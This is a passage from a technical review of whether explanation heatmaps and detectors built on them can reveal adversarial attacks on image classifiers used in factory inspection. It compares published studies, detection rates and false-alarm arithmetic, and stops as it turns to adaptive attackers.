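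A fair test therefore needs four groups of images: clean and correctly classified, clean but misclassified, attacked and misclassified, and attacked but still correctly classified. Comparing them in pairs separates the effects:

| Comparison | What differs between the groups |
|---|---|
| Clean and correct, attacked and fooled | The perturbation and the prediction |
| Clean but wrong, attacked and fooled | Mainly the perturbation, if the predicted classes match |
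| Clean and correct, attacked but still correct | Mainly the perturbation |
| Clean and correct, clean but wrong | The prediction, and often how hard the image is |

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 at telling successful attacks from clean images that the model classifies correctly, but only 0.5, or chance, at telling them from clean images that the model misclassifies. This detector recognizes the model's mistakes rather than attacks. A factory could still use it to stop bad parts, but an alarm would not be evidence of an attack. The detector would also have to identify mistakes better than simpler signs do, such as low confidence.

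Mistakes on clean images are the hardest group to collect. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's steel classifier made only two on 270 test images, and at that rate researchers would need about 13,500 images to find 100 mistakes. The misclassified images would also tend to be ambiguous, with lower classifier confidence than the attacked images, so a careful test would compare images with similar confidence.

Drawing a heatmap for every class, whatever the network predicts, would remove the differences that arise only because the predicted class has changed. With Grad-CAM, this takes little compute if there are only two or three classes. Some differences between easy and difficult images would remain, so the test would still need to include unattacked images that the network misclassifies.

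### How faithful are the maps?

A heatmap can help reveal an attack only if it depends on what the network computes. A map is faithful if it highlights the parts of the image that influence the output, and plausible if it highlights what a person would expect. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can be either one without being the other. If a network relies on the background, a faithful map highlights the background and looks wrong, while a map that highlights the object is misleading. Nobody can mark in advance which evidence the network will use, even if they can mark where the defect is.

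*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two widely used tests of explanation methods. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. A method so insensitive to the network's weights would be a poor basis for detecting an attack that exploits them.

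Judging the maps by eye was misleading. With methods that multiply slopes by pixel values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the weight test a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing it rules out only the worst failures. The 2018 experiments did not cover LIME or SHAP.

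Deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly. Software removes parts of an image, starting with the most highly scored, and records how quickly the class probability falls. A smaller area under the probability curve means that the highly scored parts had more influence on the prediction. On 200 test images in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the area was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for random deletion. Grad-CAM++, a variant with sharper maps, did worse than Grad-CAM, at 0.110. The network used evidence from the whole hand, while the sharper maps covered mainly the fingers.

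Other results for Grad-CAM are weaker. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in score with the heatmaps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.254, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for the earlier methods they tested.

The result also depends on how the test removes parts of the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven methods on a network that classifies breast scans. With patches blacked out, Grad-CAM's area was 0.347, barely better than 0.355 for random deletion. Black patches look unlike any normal scan and can disrupt the network's output wherever they are. When the researchers instead made the network ignore the patches, Grad-CAM's area was 0.336 and random deletion's was 0.512.

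They then averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all the classes to remove the dependence on a chosen class. The area rose to 0.475, and most of the advantage over random deletion disappeared. Much of a Grad-CAM map's faithfulness therefore seems to come from being given the class to explain, the same information that causes the confound in attack tests. The network was only 57% accurate, so the figures may differ for a good inspection model.

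*XAI-Enhanced Semantic Segmentation Models for Visual Quality Inspection* (Clement, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides the evidence closest to factory inspection. It compared five methods related to Grad-CAM on photographs of power lines and towers. HiResCAM had the best faithfulness scores and Grad-CAM++ had the best overlap with the objects on two of three measures, but the differences were small. The faithfulness scores also came from average drop and average increase, two measures that *SVD-Fusion CAM* avoids because later research found a flaw in them.

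A good score on a standard test can be misleading. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that an explanation method can achieve leading scores in insertion tests, which restore parts of an image instead of deleting them, by triggering computations that the original image does not support. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability has to be assessed for each combination of network and explanation method. A factory that replaces either one would need to test its heatmaps again, on both clean and attacked images, since heatmaps that are faithful on clean images may not be faithful under attack.

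## Can a person see from a heatmap that an image was attacked?

Even a faithful heatmap helps detect an attack only if a person or program recognizes that it looks wrong. The most direct evidence on whether people can recognize this comes from a study of threaded fasteners such as screws, bolts and nuts.

### The fastener study

Tummala, Agarwal and colleagues used white-box FGSM to attack a network that identifies fasteners during assembly (*Evaluating the Impact of Cyberattacks on AI-Based Machine Vision Systems*, presented at ASME's mechanical engineering congress, IMECE). They had built the network, an EfficientNet-B0, for an earlier paper, with Grad-CAM heatmaps to explain each answer.

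The attack reduced both the network's accuracy and its confidence. The attacked images produced "skewed heat maps", which the researchers count as detection. People still identified the attacked images with high accuracy and confidence, so the researchers suggest human review to limit the damage.

The abstract gives no figures for ε, the number of images, the number of participants, or the accuracy of either the network or the people. It also gives no false alarm rate. Without one, the claim of detection can't be judged, because an inspector who called every heatmap skewed would catch every attack. The abstract doesn't define "skewed" or mention whether the participants saw the heatmaps. Some of the skew may reflect the change in predicted class, which an ordinary mistake by the network would also cause.

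The study claims that people can classify attacked images and, separately, that heatmaps reveal attacks. Someone who sees a bolt in a picture labelled "nut" knows without a heatmap that the network is wrong, but can't tell whether an attacker caused the mistake. For the second claim to hold, an inspector must be able to distinguish heatmaps of attacked images from heatmaps of ordinary mistakes, as well as from those of correct classifications.

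### Heatmaps that hardly moved

Nur and Sadat reached the opposite conclusion about heatmaps. They used 189 ImageNet photographs, each showing a single object that a segmentation program had outlined cleanly. Their budget was 2.5%, which is about six grey levels if it is a percentage of the full pixel range. The iterative attack took ten steps.

For each photograph, they kept the 15% of pixels that contributed most to the network's answer and compared them with the object's outline. Overlap is the area the two share, divided by the area at least one covers. The error is the root mean square difference between the two, so a lower error means a closer match.

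| Method | Overlap, clean | FGSM | Iterative | Error, clean | FGSM | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.66% | 33.67% | 32.75% | 37.40% | 37.95% | 38.43% |
| SmoothGrad | 19.83% | 19.63% | 19.46% | 36.21% | 36.46% | 36.66% |
| LIME | 24.78% | 24.57% | 24.63% | 43.28% | 43.59% | 44.37% |

Both attacks sharply reduced accuracy, but none of these figures changed much. Nur and Sadat conclude that these methods, combined with these two measures, do not reveal an attack.

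This doesn't contradict the fastener study, because Tummala and colleagues describe how heatmaps look, while Nur and Sadat averaged the overlap over all 189 photographs, including those that the attack failed to change. Nur and Sadat also never compared a photograph's clean heatmap with its attacked one.

The unsuccessful attacks explain only part of the result. The network classified 170 photographs correctly before the attacks, 111 under FGSM and 86 under the iterative attack, so FGSM caused at least 59 new errors and the iterative attack at least 84. Even if the whole fall in Grad-CAM's overlap came from these newly misclassified photographs, their average overlap would have fallen by only about three points under FGSM and four under the iterative attack.

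A larger problem is that overlap ignores movement within the object. Suppose a bolt covers 40% of the picture and the heatmap highlights 15% of the picture, all of it on the bolt. The overlap is 15/40, or 37.5%, whether the highlight is on the head or the thread, though an inspector would notice the difference. Averaging can also hide changes, because a heatmap that moves off its object can cancel out one that moves onto its object. Nur and Sadat themselves suggest that the measures may not be sensitive enough, and their sample pictures show heatmaps changing under attack.

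### Cats, dogs and a single pixel

The heatmaps changed most strikingly in a case study from Gdańsk University of Technology. Klawikowska, Mikołajczyk and Grochowski (2020), in *Explainable AI for Inspecting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, trained a VGG16 network to tell cats from dogs in pictures of 112 by 112 pixels. They explained its answers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network, dividing the output among each layer's inputs until every pixel has a share. In the heatmaps, red pixels contributed most to the answer and blue ones least.

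The researchers compared FGSM with a one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel and needs only the network's outputs. The one-pixel attack tries many candidate pixels, keeps those that push the network towards a wrong answer, and creates new candidates from them. In the example pictures, FGSM almost reversed the heatmap's colours, while the one-pixel attack concentrated the heatmap on the altered pixel.

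These are successful attacks, unlike many of those in Nur and Sadat's averages. The network was 85.80% accurate on 2,000 clean test images and 58.37% accurate on a mixed set of 2,000 clean images and 940 images attacked with FGSM. It would have this lower accuracy if it misclassified every attacked image. But with only two classes, evidence for "dog" is largely evidence against "cat", so the change of answer could itself reverse the colours.

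The heatmap of a one-pixel attack seems the easiest to recognize, because people don't expect the classification of a cat photo to depend on one dot. It would be harder to recognize on an inspection line, where a pinhole or a speck of dirt should also produce a heatmap concentrated on a tiny spot.

Some of the clean pictures had odd heatmaps too. The network classified one cat correctly but relied mostly on text printed on the photograph. For a dog behind bars, it used only the bars, because most of the animals behind bars in the training pictures were dogs. An inspector who treated odd heatmaps as signs of an attack would have raised a false alarm for both.

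A heatmap can look strange even when the network's answer is right. After adversarial training, the network classified the FGSM example correctly, but its heatmap was still noisy. Klawikowska and colleagues suggest that differences between heatmaps could help identify the type of attack. They call their results preliminary and qualitative, and they did not test whether people could tell the heatmaps apart.

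### Recognizing the object and noticing the change

The claim that people can classify attacked images has better support, at least when they have time to look. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) tested 349 people on handwritten digits, using an attack that changes relatively few pixels by a large amount. Participants correctly classified 95% of the altered digits and 95.3% of the unaltered ones. When the distortion exceeded about 14%, they classified 71% correctly.

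Time pressure weakens this advantage. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that perturbations designed to fool neural networks also made people choose the wrong class more often, even when the right one was among the options. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbations vertically, so that they were just as strong overall but no longer lined up with the picture. The paper concludes that strong attacks can transfer from networks to people. An inspector who only glances at each image may therefore be less reliable than the digit results suggest.

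Noticing that someone has altered a picture is harder than recognizing what it shows. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked people whether images had been perturbed, without showing them heatmaps. Participants almost always missed the weakest perturbations. At ε = 4.8, presumably grey levels out of 255, they noticed the change at what the researchers call a semi-consistent rate.

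FGSM nearly halved the accuracy of Inception v3 by changing each pixel by at most two grey levels. A heatmap would be most useful against attacks this small, since a person can see almost no sign of them in the image itself.

### Heatmaps and attacked photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, came closest to testing this. They showed 320 people photographs with the network's answer and its confidence, and asked whether each answer was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap. Each participant judged 30 test images, a random mix of attacked and unaltered ones, without being told which were which. Half the experiment used everyday ImageNet subjects, and half used dogs of 120 breeds.

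The researchers attacked a ResNet-34 network using 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. Weaker attacks often stopped working once the image had been saved as a JPEG file. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested three other aids:

- Extremal perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score.
- Salient object detection highlights the most prominent object and ignores the classifier.
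- Nearest neighbours are the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class.

The network was wrong about every attacked image in the test, so participants were correct whenever they rejected its answer for one of those images. The table gives approximate shares, calculated from the paper's averages for all images and for unaltered ones.

| Aid, in addition to confidence | Everyday subjects, attacked | Dogs, attacked |
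|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 70% | 65% |
| Extremal perturbation | 75% | 59% |
| Salient object detection | 72% | 67% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75% | 58% |

Each figure is based on roughly 300 to 350 judgements, so differences of less than about seven points could be due to chance. Grad-CAM made no clear difference in either group. It also did no better than salient object detection, whose heatmaps contain no information about the network. On the dog images, extremal perturbation and nearest neighbours made people noticeably worse at rejecting wrong answers.

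Nguyen and colleagues explain that the heatmaps often marked a broad region of the dog's body without picking out a feature that separates the breeds. On ImageNet, the heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether or not the network was right. This fits the nearly constant overlap that Nur and Sadat found. Overlap was also a poor guide to how much a heatmap helped participants, since its correlation with their accuracy was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday subjects and close to zero in the other cases.

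Familiarity with the technology made little difference. Five machine learning researchers who used Grad-CAM rejected 32 of 46 wrong answers on attacked images, or 70%, the same rate as the lay participants.

The experiment may even overstate how well people did. The attack's budget of 16 grey levels was more than three times the level at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants began to notice changes. Some people may therefore have distrusted the network because the picture looked noisy, although the researchers assumed that the visible traces of the attack were too small to affect anyone's judgement. Participants also weren't asked whether an image had been attacked, so rejecting the network's answer doesn't show that they suspected an attack.

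*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that heatmaps helped people catch the network's errors, and helped more than example pictures did. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of everyday photographs, example pictures did better than heatmaps. But "natural adversarial images" are unaltered photographs that happen to confuse classifiers. The result therefore supports using heatmaps to find mistakes in general, but does not show whether they reveal mistakes caused by an attack.

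For a factory, the difference between everyday subjects and dogs may matter more than the choice of heatmap. Anyone can see a double print, so an inspector could reject a wrong answer from the picture alone. The shaver caps with flow lines are harder to judge, like the dogs, because they closely resemble good caps. But trained inspectors know their products better than most people know dog breeds, so they may do better than the lay participants did.

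### A test with factory workers

Heatmaps can help inspectors when nobody is attacking the system. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight workers each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as missing or wrong components. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from the software, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps of suspected defects. A second experiment gave 113 US radiologists a similar task with 50 chest X-rays.

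Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the good items that people pass and the defective ones that they catch.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct software answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
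| Wrong software answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | 10.71 s | 10.29 s |

The workers with heatmaps found more defects without taking longer. They were also better at overruling the software when it was wrong, which they would need to do under attack. But that second result is based on very few images, because the software's accuracy implies that it made only five mistakes on the 200 boards, missing two defects and rejecting three good boards. It also made five mistakes on the X-rays, where radiologists with heatmaps overruled it less often than those without.

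Neither experiment included attacked images, and an attack could make the heatmaps hinder workers instead of helping them. The Siemens heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one. Khan and Krawczyk's attack on an anomaly detector lowered the scores of defective areas and raised those of good areas. If software draws its heatmap from such scores, the attack moves the highlights away from the defect and onto good areas of the product. A worker who has learned to look at the highlighted areas would then be less likely to find the defect.

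Grad-CAM heatmaps are also harder to judge when an attack gets a defective part classified as "good". People generally expect the evidence for a double print to be a second outline, but the evidence for a good print is mostly the absence of faults, which has no particular location. The inspector would therefore have to learn what normal heatmaps for good parts look like. This is easier on a production line than with a collection of photographs, because every part is in the same position under the same light.

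### Speed, fatigue and reliance on the machine

The Siemens workers took about five seconds per picture. At that pace, one person would need nearly 28 hours to review the 20,000 parts that the line in the earlier example inspects each day. Reviewing only the 297 rejected parts would take about 25 minutes, but it would miss the escapes, which are among the parts that pass.

Inspectors could instead check the heatmaps for a random sample of passed parts. A sample of 1,000 would take about 83 minutes. If an attacker altered a quarter of the images of defective parts, so that 19 defects a day got through, the sample would contain about one of them. If the inspector also found 2% of clean heatmaps odd, the sample would produce about 20 false alarms and at most one or two real discoveries. To decide most of these cases, the inspector would have to examine the picture or the part itself, which could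 reveal the defect without the heatmap.

Long shifts make this harder. In data labelling experiments described by Rožanec and colleagues, people became less accurate over time, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. They also note that human vision copes well with variety and change, while inspectors look at the same product again and again, and that inspectors differ in their judgements. The Siemens workers had at most 35 minutes for the whole task, so their results don't show how well heatmaps would work at the end of a shift.

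People may also trust the machine too much. Rožanec and colleagues cite research in which people tended to shift responsibility for decisions onto machines, and warn that people who rely heavily on machines can miss the cases that need their own judgement. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar tendency. On unaltered dog pictures, participants accepted 67% of the network's answers when they saw only its confidence, 69% with Grad-CAM and 73% with extremal perturbation. An evasion attack benefits from this tendency because the heatmap appears to support the wrong answer.

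Rožanec and colleagues propose checking whether inspectors are still paying attention by mixing in synthetic images whose correct labels are known. A factory could add attacked images in the same way, some with heatmaps and some without, and measure how often its inspectors notice them.

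## Can software detect attacks from explanations?

Software can check the explanation of every image on a production line, which no inspector has time to do. Most detectors of this kind follow the same recipe:

1. Compute an explanation for each of many clean images.
2. Reduce each explanation to a number or a list of numbers.
3. Learn which values are normal for clean images.
4. Set a threshold, and raise an alarm when a new image's values are further from normal than the threshold allows.

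At the logo station in Drachten, the number might be the share of the heatmap that lies on the letters. If this share averages 80% on clean prints, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the software could flag every print below 65%. Such a simple measure would probably miss many attacks, since Nur and Sadat found that heatmaps overlapped with the object almost as much after an attack as before. Most published detectors use whole heatmaps or hundreds of numbers per image.

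A supervised detector learns to tell attacked images from clean ones, so it needs examples of both. An unsupervised detector learns from clean images alone and flags whatever looks unusual. Factories have thousands of clean images and normally no attacked ones, which favours unsupervised detectors. But these may also raise false alarms over a new batch of plastic or a dusty lens.

### Two early detectors

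Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a supervised detector on SHAP values. They computed these values for neurons in the network's penultimate layer rather than for pixels. This layer summarizes the image just before the network chooses a class. Each neuron gets one SHAP value per class. Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each image yields 640 SHAP values. Their network for handwritten digits yields 1,280 per image.

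In one example, an attack made the network classify a car as a cat. The car's 640 numbers then looked partly like the pattern typical of cars and partly like the one typical of cats. The researchers suggest that the attack had changed the fragile features but not the robust ones.

They generated targeted attacks with many methods, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and kept only the successful ones. They then trained a small network to separate the attacked images from clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.966 on the photographs and 0.967 on the digits. When they left each attack out of training in turn and tested the detector on it, the overall AUROC was 0.965 on the photographs and 0.973 on the digits.

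These unseen attacks could resemble ones used in training, because the researchers treated each combination of an algorithm and a way of measuring the perturbation as a separate attack. When they left out one version of PGD, training could still include another version or the closely related basic iterative method.

The choice of clean images may also have made the detector's task easier. The photograph network was 93.39% accurate on 10,000 test images, so it classified 9,339 correctly. The detector's test set contained exactly 9,339 clean photographs, which suggests that the researchers removed every photograph the network got wrong. If so, the detector never had to distinguish attacks from the network's ordinary mistakes.

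It is also unclear how much the explanation contributed. If the software explains the raw class scores, which are linear in the values *a*ᵢ of the penultimate layer, and treats the neurons as independent, the SHAP value of neuron *i* for class *j* is

φᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ (*a*ᵢ − average *a*ᵢ)

Because the weights *w*ᵢⱼ are the same for every image, the 640 numbers are just the 64 neuron values, shifted and multiplied by constants. A detector that used the 64 values directly might work as well, but Fidel and colleagues did not test one.

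Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, trained a detector without attacked images. They computed the gradient saliency map of each training digit for the class that the network predicted. For each of the ten classes, they then trained an autoencoder, a network that here compresses a map's 784 values into 64 and rebuilds the map from them. An autoencoder trained only on clean maps rebuilds unusual ones poorly, so the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the threshold for that class.

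With a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 grey levels, the average AUROC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for both PGD and the momentum iterative method, a variant of the basic iterative method in which each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. At half that budget, the average was still above 0.95 for FGSM and above 0.97 for the other two.

Using one autoencoder per class partly solves the problem of the predicted class. When the network classifies a digit as 9, the detector compares its map only with clean maps for 9, so a change of class alone doesn't raise an alarm. But a badly written 4 misclassified as a 9 would probably also have an unusual map. The network was more than 98% accurate, so it misclassified fewer than 200 of the 10,000 clean test digits, too few to affect the AUROC much even if the detector flagged them all.

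### From digits to photographs

Handwritten digits are an easy test because they are centred on a plain background. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tried explanation-based detection on more varied images. Their detector adds random noise to each image and measures how much the network's raw scores and the explanation each change. The explanation method is Integrated Gradients, which adds up each pixel's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

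The table gives some of the AUROC values. VGG and ResNet are two network designs.

| Attack and budget | Digits | Photographs, VGG | Photographs, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| FGSM, 64/255 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| PGD, 64/255 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Basic iterative method, 8/255 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Basic iterative method, 64/255 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

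On the photographs, the detector did worst against the smallest perturbations, which people also find hardest to notice. On the digits, it caught PGD almost perfectly but barely beat chance against the basic iterative method, although the two attacks are nearly the same.

The researchers also tested a simpler detector that measures only how spread out the explanation's scores are. It averaged 0.90 on the digits, but on the photographs it averaged 0.51 with VGG and 0.61 with ResNet. A good result on digits is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on pictures of shaver caps or solder joints.

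When the software added noise, attacked digits changed more than clean ones, but attacked photographs changed less. A factory would have to test some attacked images to find out which pattern its own images follow. Bhusal and colleagues set their thresholds using only clean images, but they chose the amount of noise by testing it on attacked images too.

They also derive that, in a single-layer network, the change in the Integrated Gradients map is proportional to the change in the network's output. If this is roughly true of deeper networks, the map adds little information to what the output already contains.

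### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) re-tested Attacks Meet Interpretability, an attack detector for face recognition that other researchers presented in 2018. The detector strengthens the neurons that respond to features such as eyes, noses and mouths, weakens the others, and raises an alarm if the network's answer changes. It is based on the idea that a sound answer should depend on features people understand.

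At its default settings, the detector caught far fewer attacks than its creators had reported:

| Attack | Published detection rate | Default setting | Setting tuned to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 91% |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 61% | 90% |
| Printed patch | 97% | 19% | 97% |

Ma and Ye could reproduce the published rates only by choosing a different value of one setting for each attack. A factory can't do this because it doesn't know in advance which attack it will face.

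They then ran the detector on 6,705 images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. With the setting at 5 instead of the default 60, it flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the face recognizer, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that had not. Because those images had been altered too, the 92% isn't a false alarm rate for clean images. Still, a detector that flags nearly every correctly recognized face would probably flag clean ones too. At the default setting, it flagged only 10 of the 4,251 attacked images that didn't fool the recognizer, but just 13 images in that run did fool it, too few to estimate a detection rate.

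The most discouraging recent result comes from a study of traffic signs, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It tested NoiseCAM, a detector that uses two methods related to Grad-CAM and finds places where their results differ. One method weights each feature map as a whole, while the other weights every position separately. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the network was 90.3% accurate on clean images.

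NoiseCAM's AUROC was 0.52 to 0.53 under FGSM with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.10. A detector that used only the network's confidence scored 0.78 to 0.83. As the budget grew, the attack fooled the network more often, but the share of attacked images that NoiseCAM caught fell from 45% to 32%. Pan and colleagues found that the heatmaps of attacked signs mostly stayed on the same parts of the sign and became slightly fainter or more diffuse.

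Confidence was a better signal, but not a practical detector either. It caught more than 90% of the attacks, but its overall accuracy was only 57% to 67%. The paper's other figures imply that the test had equal numbers of attacked and unattacked images. If so, it also flagged more than half of the unattacked images.

The low resolution and small network may partly explain NoiseCAM's failure, and the researchers note that it had done better on large photographs. Industrial cameras usually take much larger pictures, but software often shrinks them before classification, and Grad-CAM's maps are coarse even for a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

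Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, developed a heatmap method for vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. Unlike Grad-CAM, the method keeps negative values, which mark evidence against the chosen class. Dividing the total evidence for a class by the total against it gives a ratio that attacks tended to raise. On photographs with several kinds of object, using this ratio to detect attacks gave an AUROC of 0.781 for PGD and 0.842 for Carlini-Wagner.

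However, the score in this test was the difference between an attacked image's ratio and that of its clean version, which an inspection system wouldn't have. This method also gives every clean image a score of zero, and Su and Luo don't explain how they then calculated the AUROC. A factory's parts look much alike, so it could use the average ratio for clean parts instead, but somebody would have to test whether that works.

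In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain a network's answer by comparing the new image with trusted images instead of scoring pixels. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the network's weights and records each copy's loss on the new image, using the original network's answer as the label. It does the same for a small set of trusted images. If the losses on the new image and on some class of trusted images rise and fall together, the network is probably processing them in the same way. If the new image matches no class, the software raises an alarm.

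For one CIFAR-10 network, attacked images formed a separate cluster from clean ones when plotted by how closely the losses on different images moved together. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe the method as competitive at detecting attacked images, but call this evidence preliminary. They tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a network. Unlike a backdoor, an evasion attack may not need its own mechanism in the network, if Ilyas and colleagues are right that perturbations often imitate features of real images. In that case, an attacked double print could resemble trusted good prints in this test too.

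### What the industrial studies tested

None of the industrial evidence measures how well software can detect attacked inspection images from their explanations. Even explanation heatmaps have had little testing in this field. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), most inspection papers present heatmaps that highlight the right region without checking whether the highlighted pixels drive the network's answer.

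In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks Using Deep Learning*, Perales Gomez, Fernandez Maimo and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses features from explanation methods. The data for the "industrial scenarios" in the paper's full title are sensor readings over time, not images. One dataset comes from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant, and the other from Secure Water Treatment, a small plant for security research. The system under attack looks for abnormal readings, such as those from a faulty valve.

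Compared with adversarial training, the researchers' detector took about 42.5% less time to train on the chemical data and 90% less on the water data. Adversarial training also made the original system worse at finding abnormal readings. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of abnormal readings found, fell from 0.929 to 0.707 on the chemical data and from 0.972 to 0.923 on the water data. A separate detector avoids this loss because it leaves the original system unchanged.

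That advantage could carry over to cameras, but the detector's accuracy might not. A chemical plant has a few dozen sensors, each with a physical meaning, while a logo image has 79,200 pixels. Computing the explanations also made the detector slower in operation than adversarial training, though still fast enough for real-time use. Explanations for images would take more computation.

In *XAI enhancing cyber defence against adversarial attacks in industrial applications*, Makridis, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2022) used LIME, saliency maps and Grad-CAM to mask manufacturing images, then attacked the masked images with gradient methods. The images masked with LIME were more resistant to the attacks. This is robustness rather than detection, because the system is designed to give the right answer and never raises an alarm.

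Makridis and colleagues attacked images that already had their masks, but an intruder who had compromised the camera would alter the picture before the software masked it. The software would then compute the mask from the attacked image and might hide the wrong areas. A mask made from a clean image may also help the classifier in a way that wouldn't be possible in a factory, since its shape depends on the network's prediction for the clean image. To avoid running LIME on every part, the researchers propose a second network that predicts the masked image quickly, but an attacker could target that network too.

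A later study, *Explainability-Driven Defense* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), found a similar benefit without LIME. It compared three ways of masking images with Grad-CAM. All three raised accuracy under FGSM, and the blurring method helped most against PGD. Again, the system did not report attacks.

### False alarms on a line of 20,000 images

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacked images and flags 5% of clean ones, which would be a good result by the standards of these studies. On the line that inspects 20,000 parts a day, an attacker alters 100 images. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 995 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real. Lower false alarm rates would help a great deal if the detection rate stayed at 95%:

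| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 995 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 2 | 98% |

On most days there is no attack, so every alarm is false. If an attacker acts on one day a year, the detector with the 5% rate raises about 365,000 alarms over the year, and one in 3,800 is real. Inspectors would stop taking the alarms seriously long before the attack.

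To get only two false alarms a day, the factory needs a rate near 1 in 10,000. It can reach any rate by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks. The AUROC does not show how many more. For a rough idea, suppose that the scores of clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width. Each AUROC then corresponds to a particular detection rate at each false alarm rate:

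| AUROC | Example | Detected at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.994 | Ko and Lim, PGD on digits | 97% | 89% | 43% |
| 0.966 | Fidel and colleagues, photographs | 83% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.87 | Bhusal and colleagues, FGSM at 8/255 | 48% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.53 | Pan and colleagues, traffic signs | 6% | 1% | Under 1% |

These are not measured rates, and real scores may have longer or shorter tails than bell curves. But they show that a detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss most attacks in a factory.

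A low detection rate matters less if the attacker alters many images. With a 13% chance of catching each one, the detector has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of 25 attacked images, provided that the chances are independent. An inspector with only a few alarms a day could look at each flagged image carefully and would see the double print that the network had classified as good. However, if all the images come from the same attack on the same kind of part, the chances might not be independent, and the detector may miss them all.

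The factory could also watch the number of alarms instead of checking each one. The detector with the 5% rate normally raises 1,000 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 31 if false alarms are independent. Attacking 100 images adds 90 alarms, or 2.9 standard deviations, just short of the usual limit on a control chart. In practice, false alarms would come in clusters, because one ageing lamp or dirty lens affects thousands of images in a row. An increase of 90 would then be much harder to notice.

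A factory can measure its false alarm rate without any attacked images. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 independent clean images with no false alarm. Fidel and colleagues tested 9,339 clean images, too few to show this. The line produces 30,000 images in a day and a half, but a sample spread over several months would include more changes in lighting and materials.

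Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) point out in *GraphRectify* that a detector built on one network's internal values can't simply be moved to another, because the new network represents images differently. This applies to detectors that use SHAP values of a penultimate layer, so replacing the inspection network means building a new detector.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of these results are for attackers who ignore the detector. An adaptive attacker knows which detector is in use and searches for an image that fools the classifier and also produces a normal explanation.

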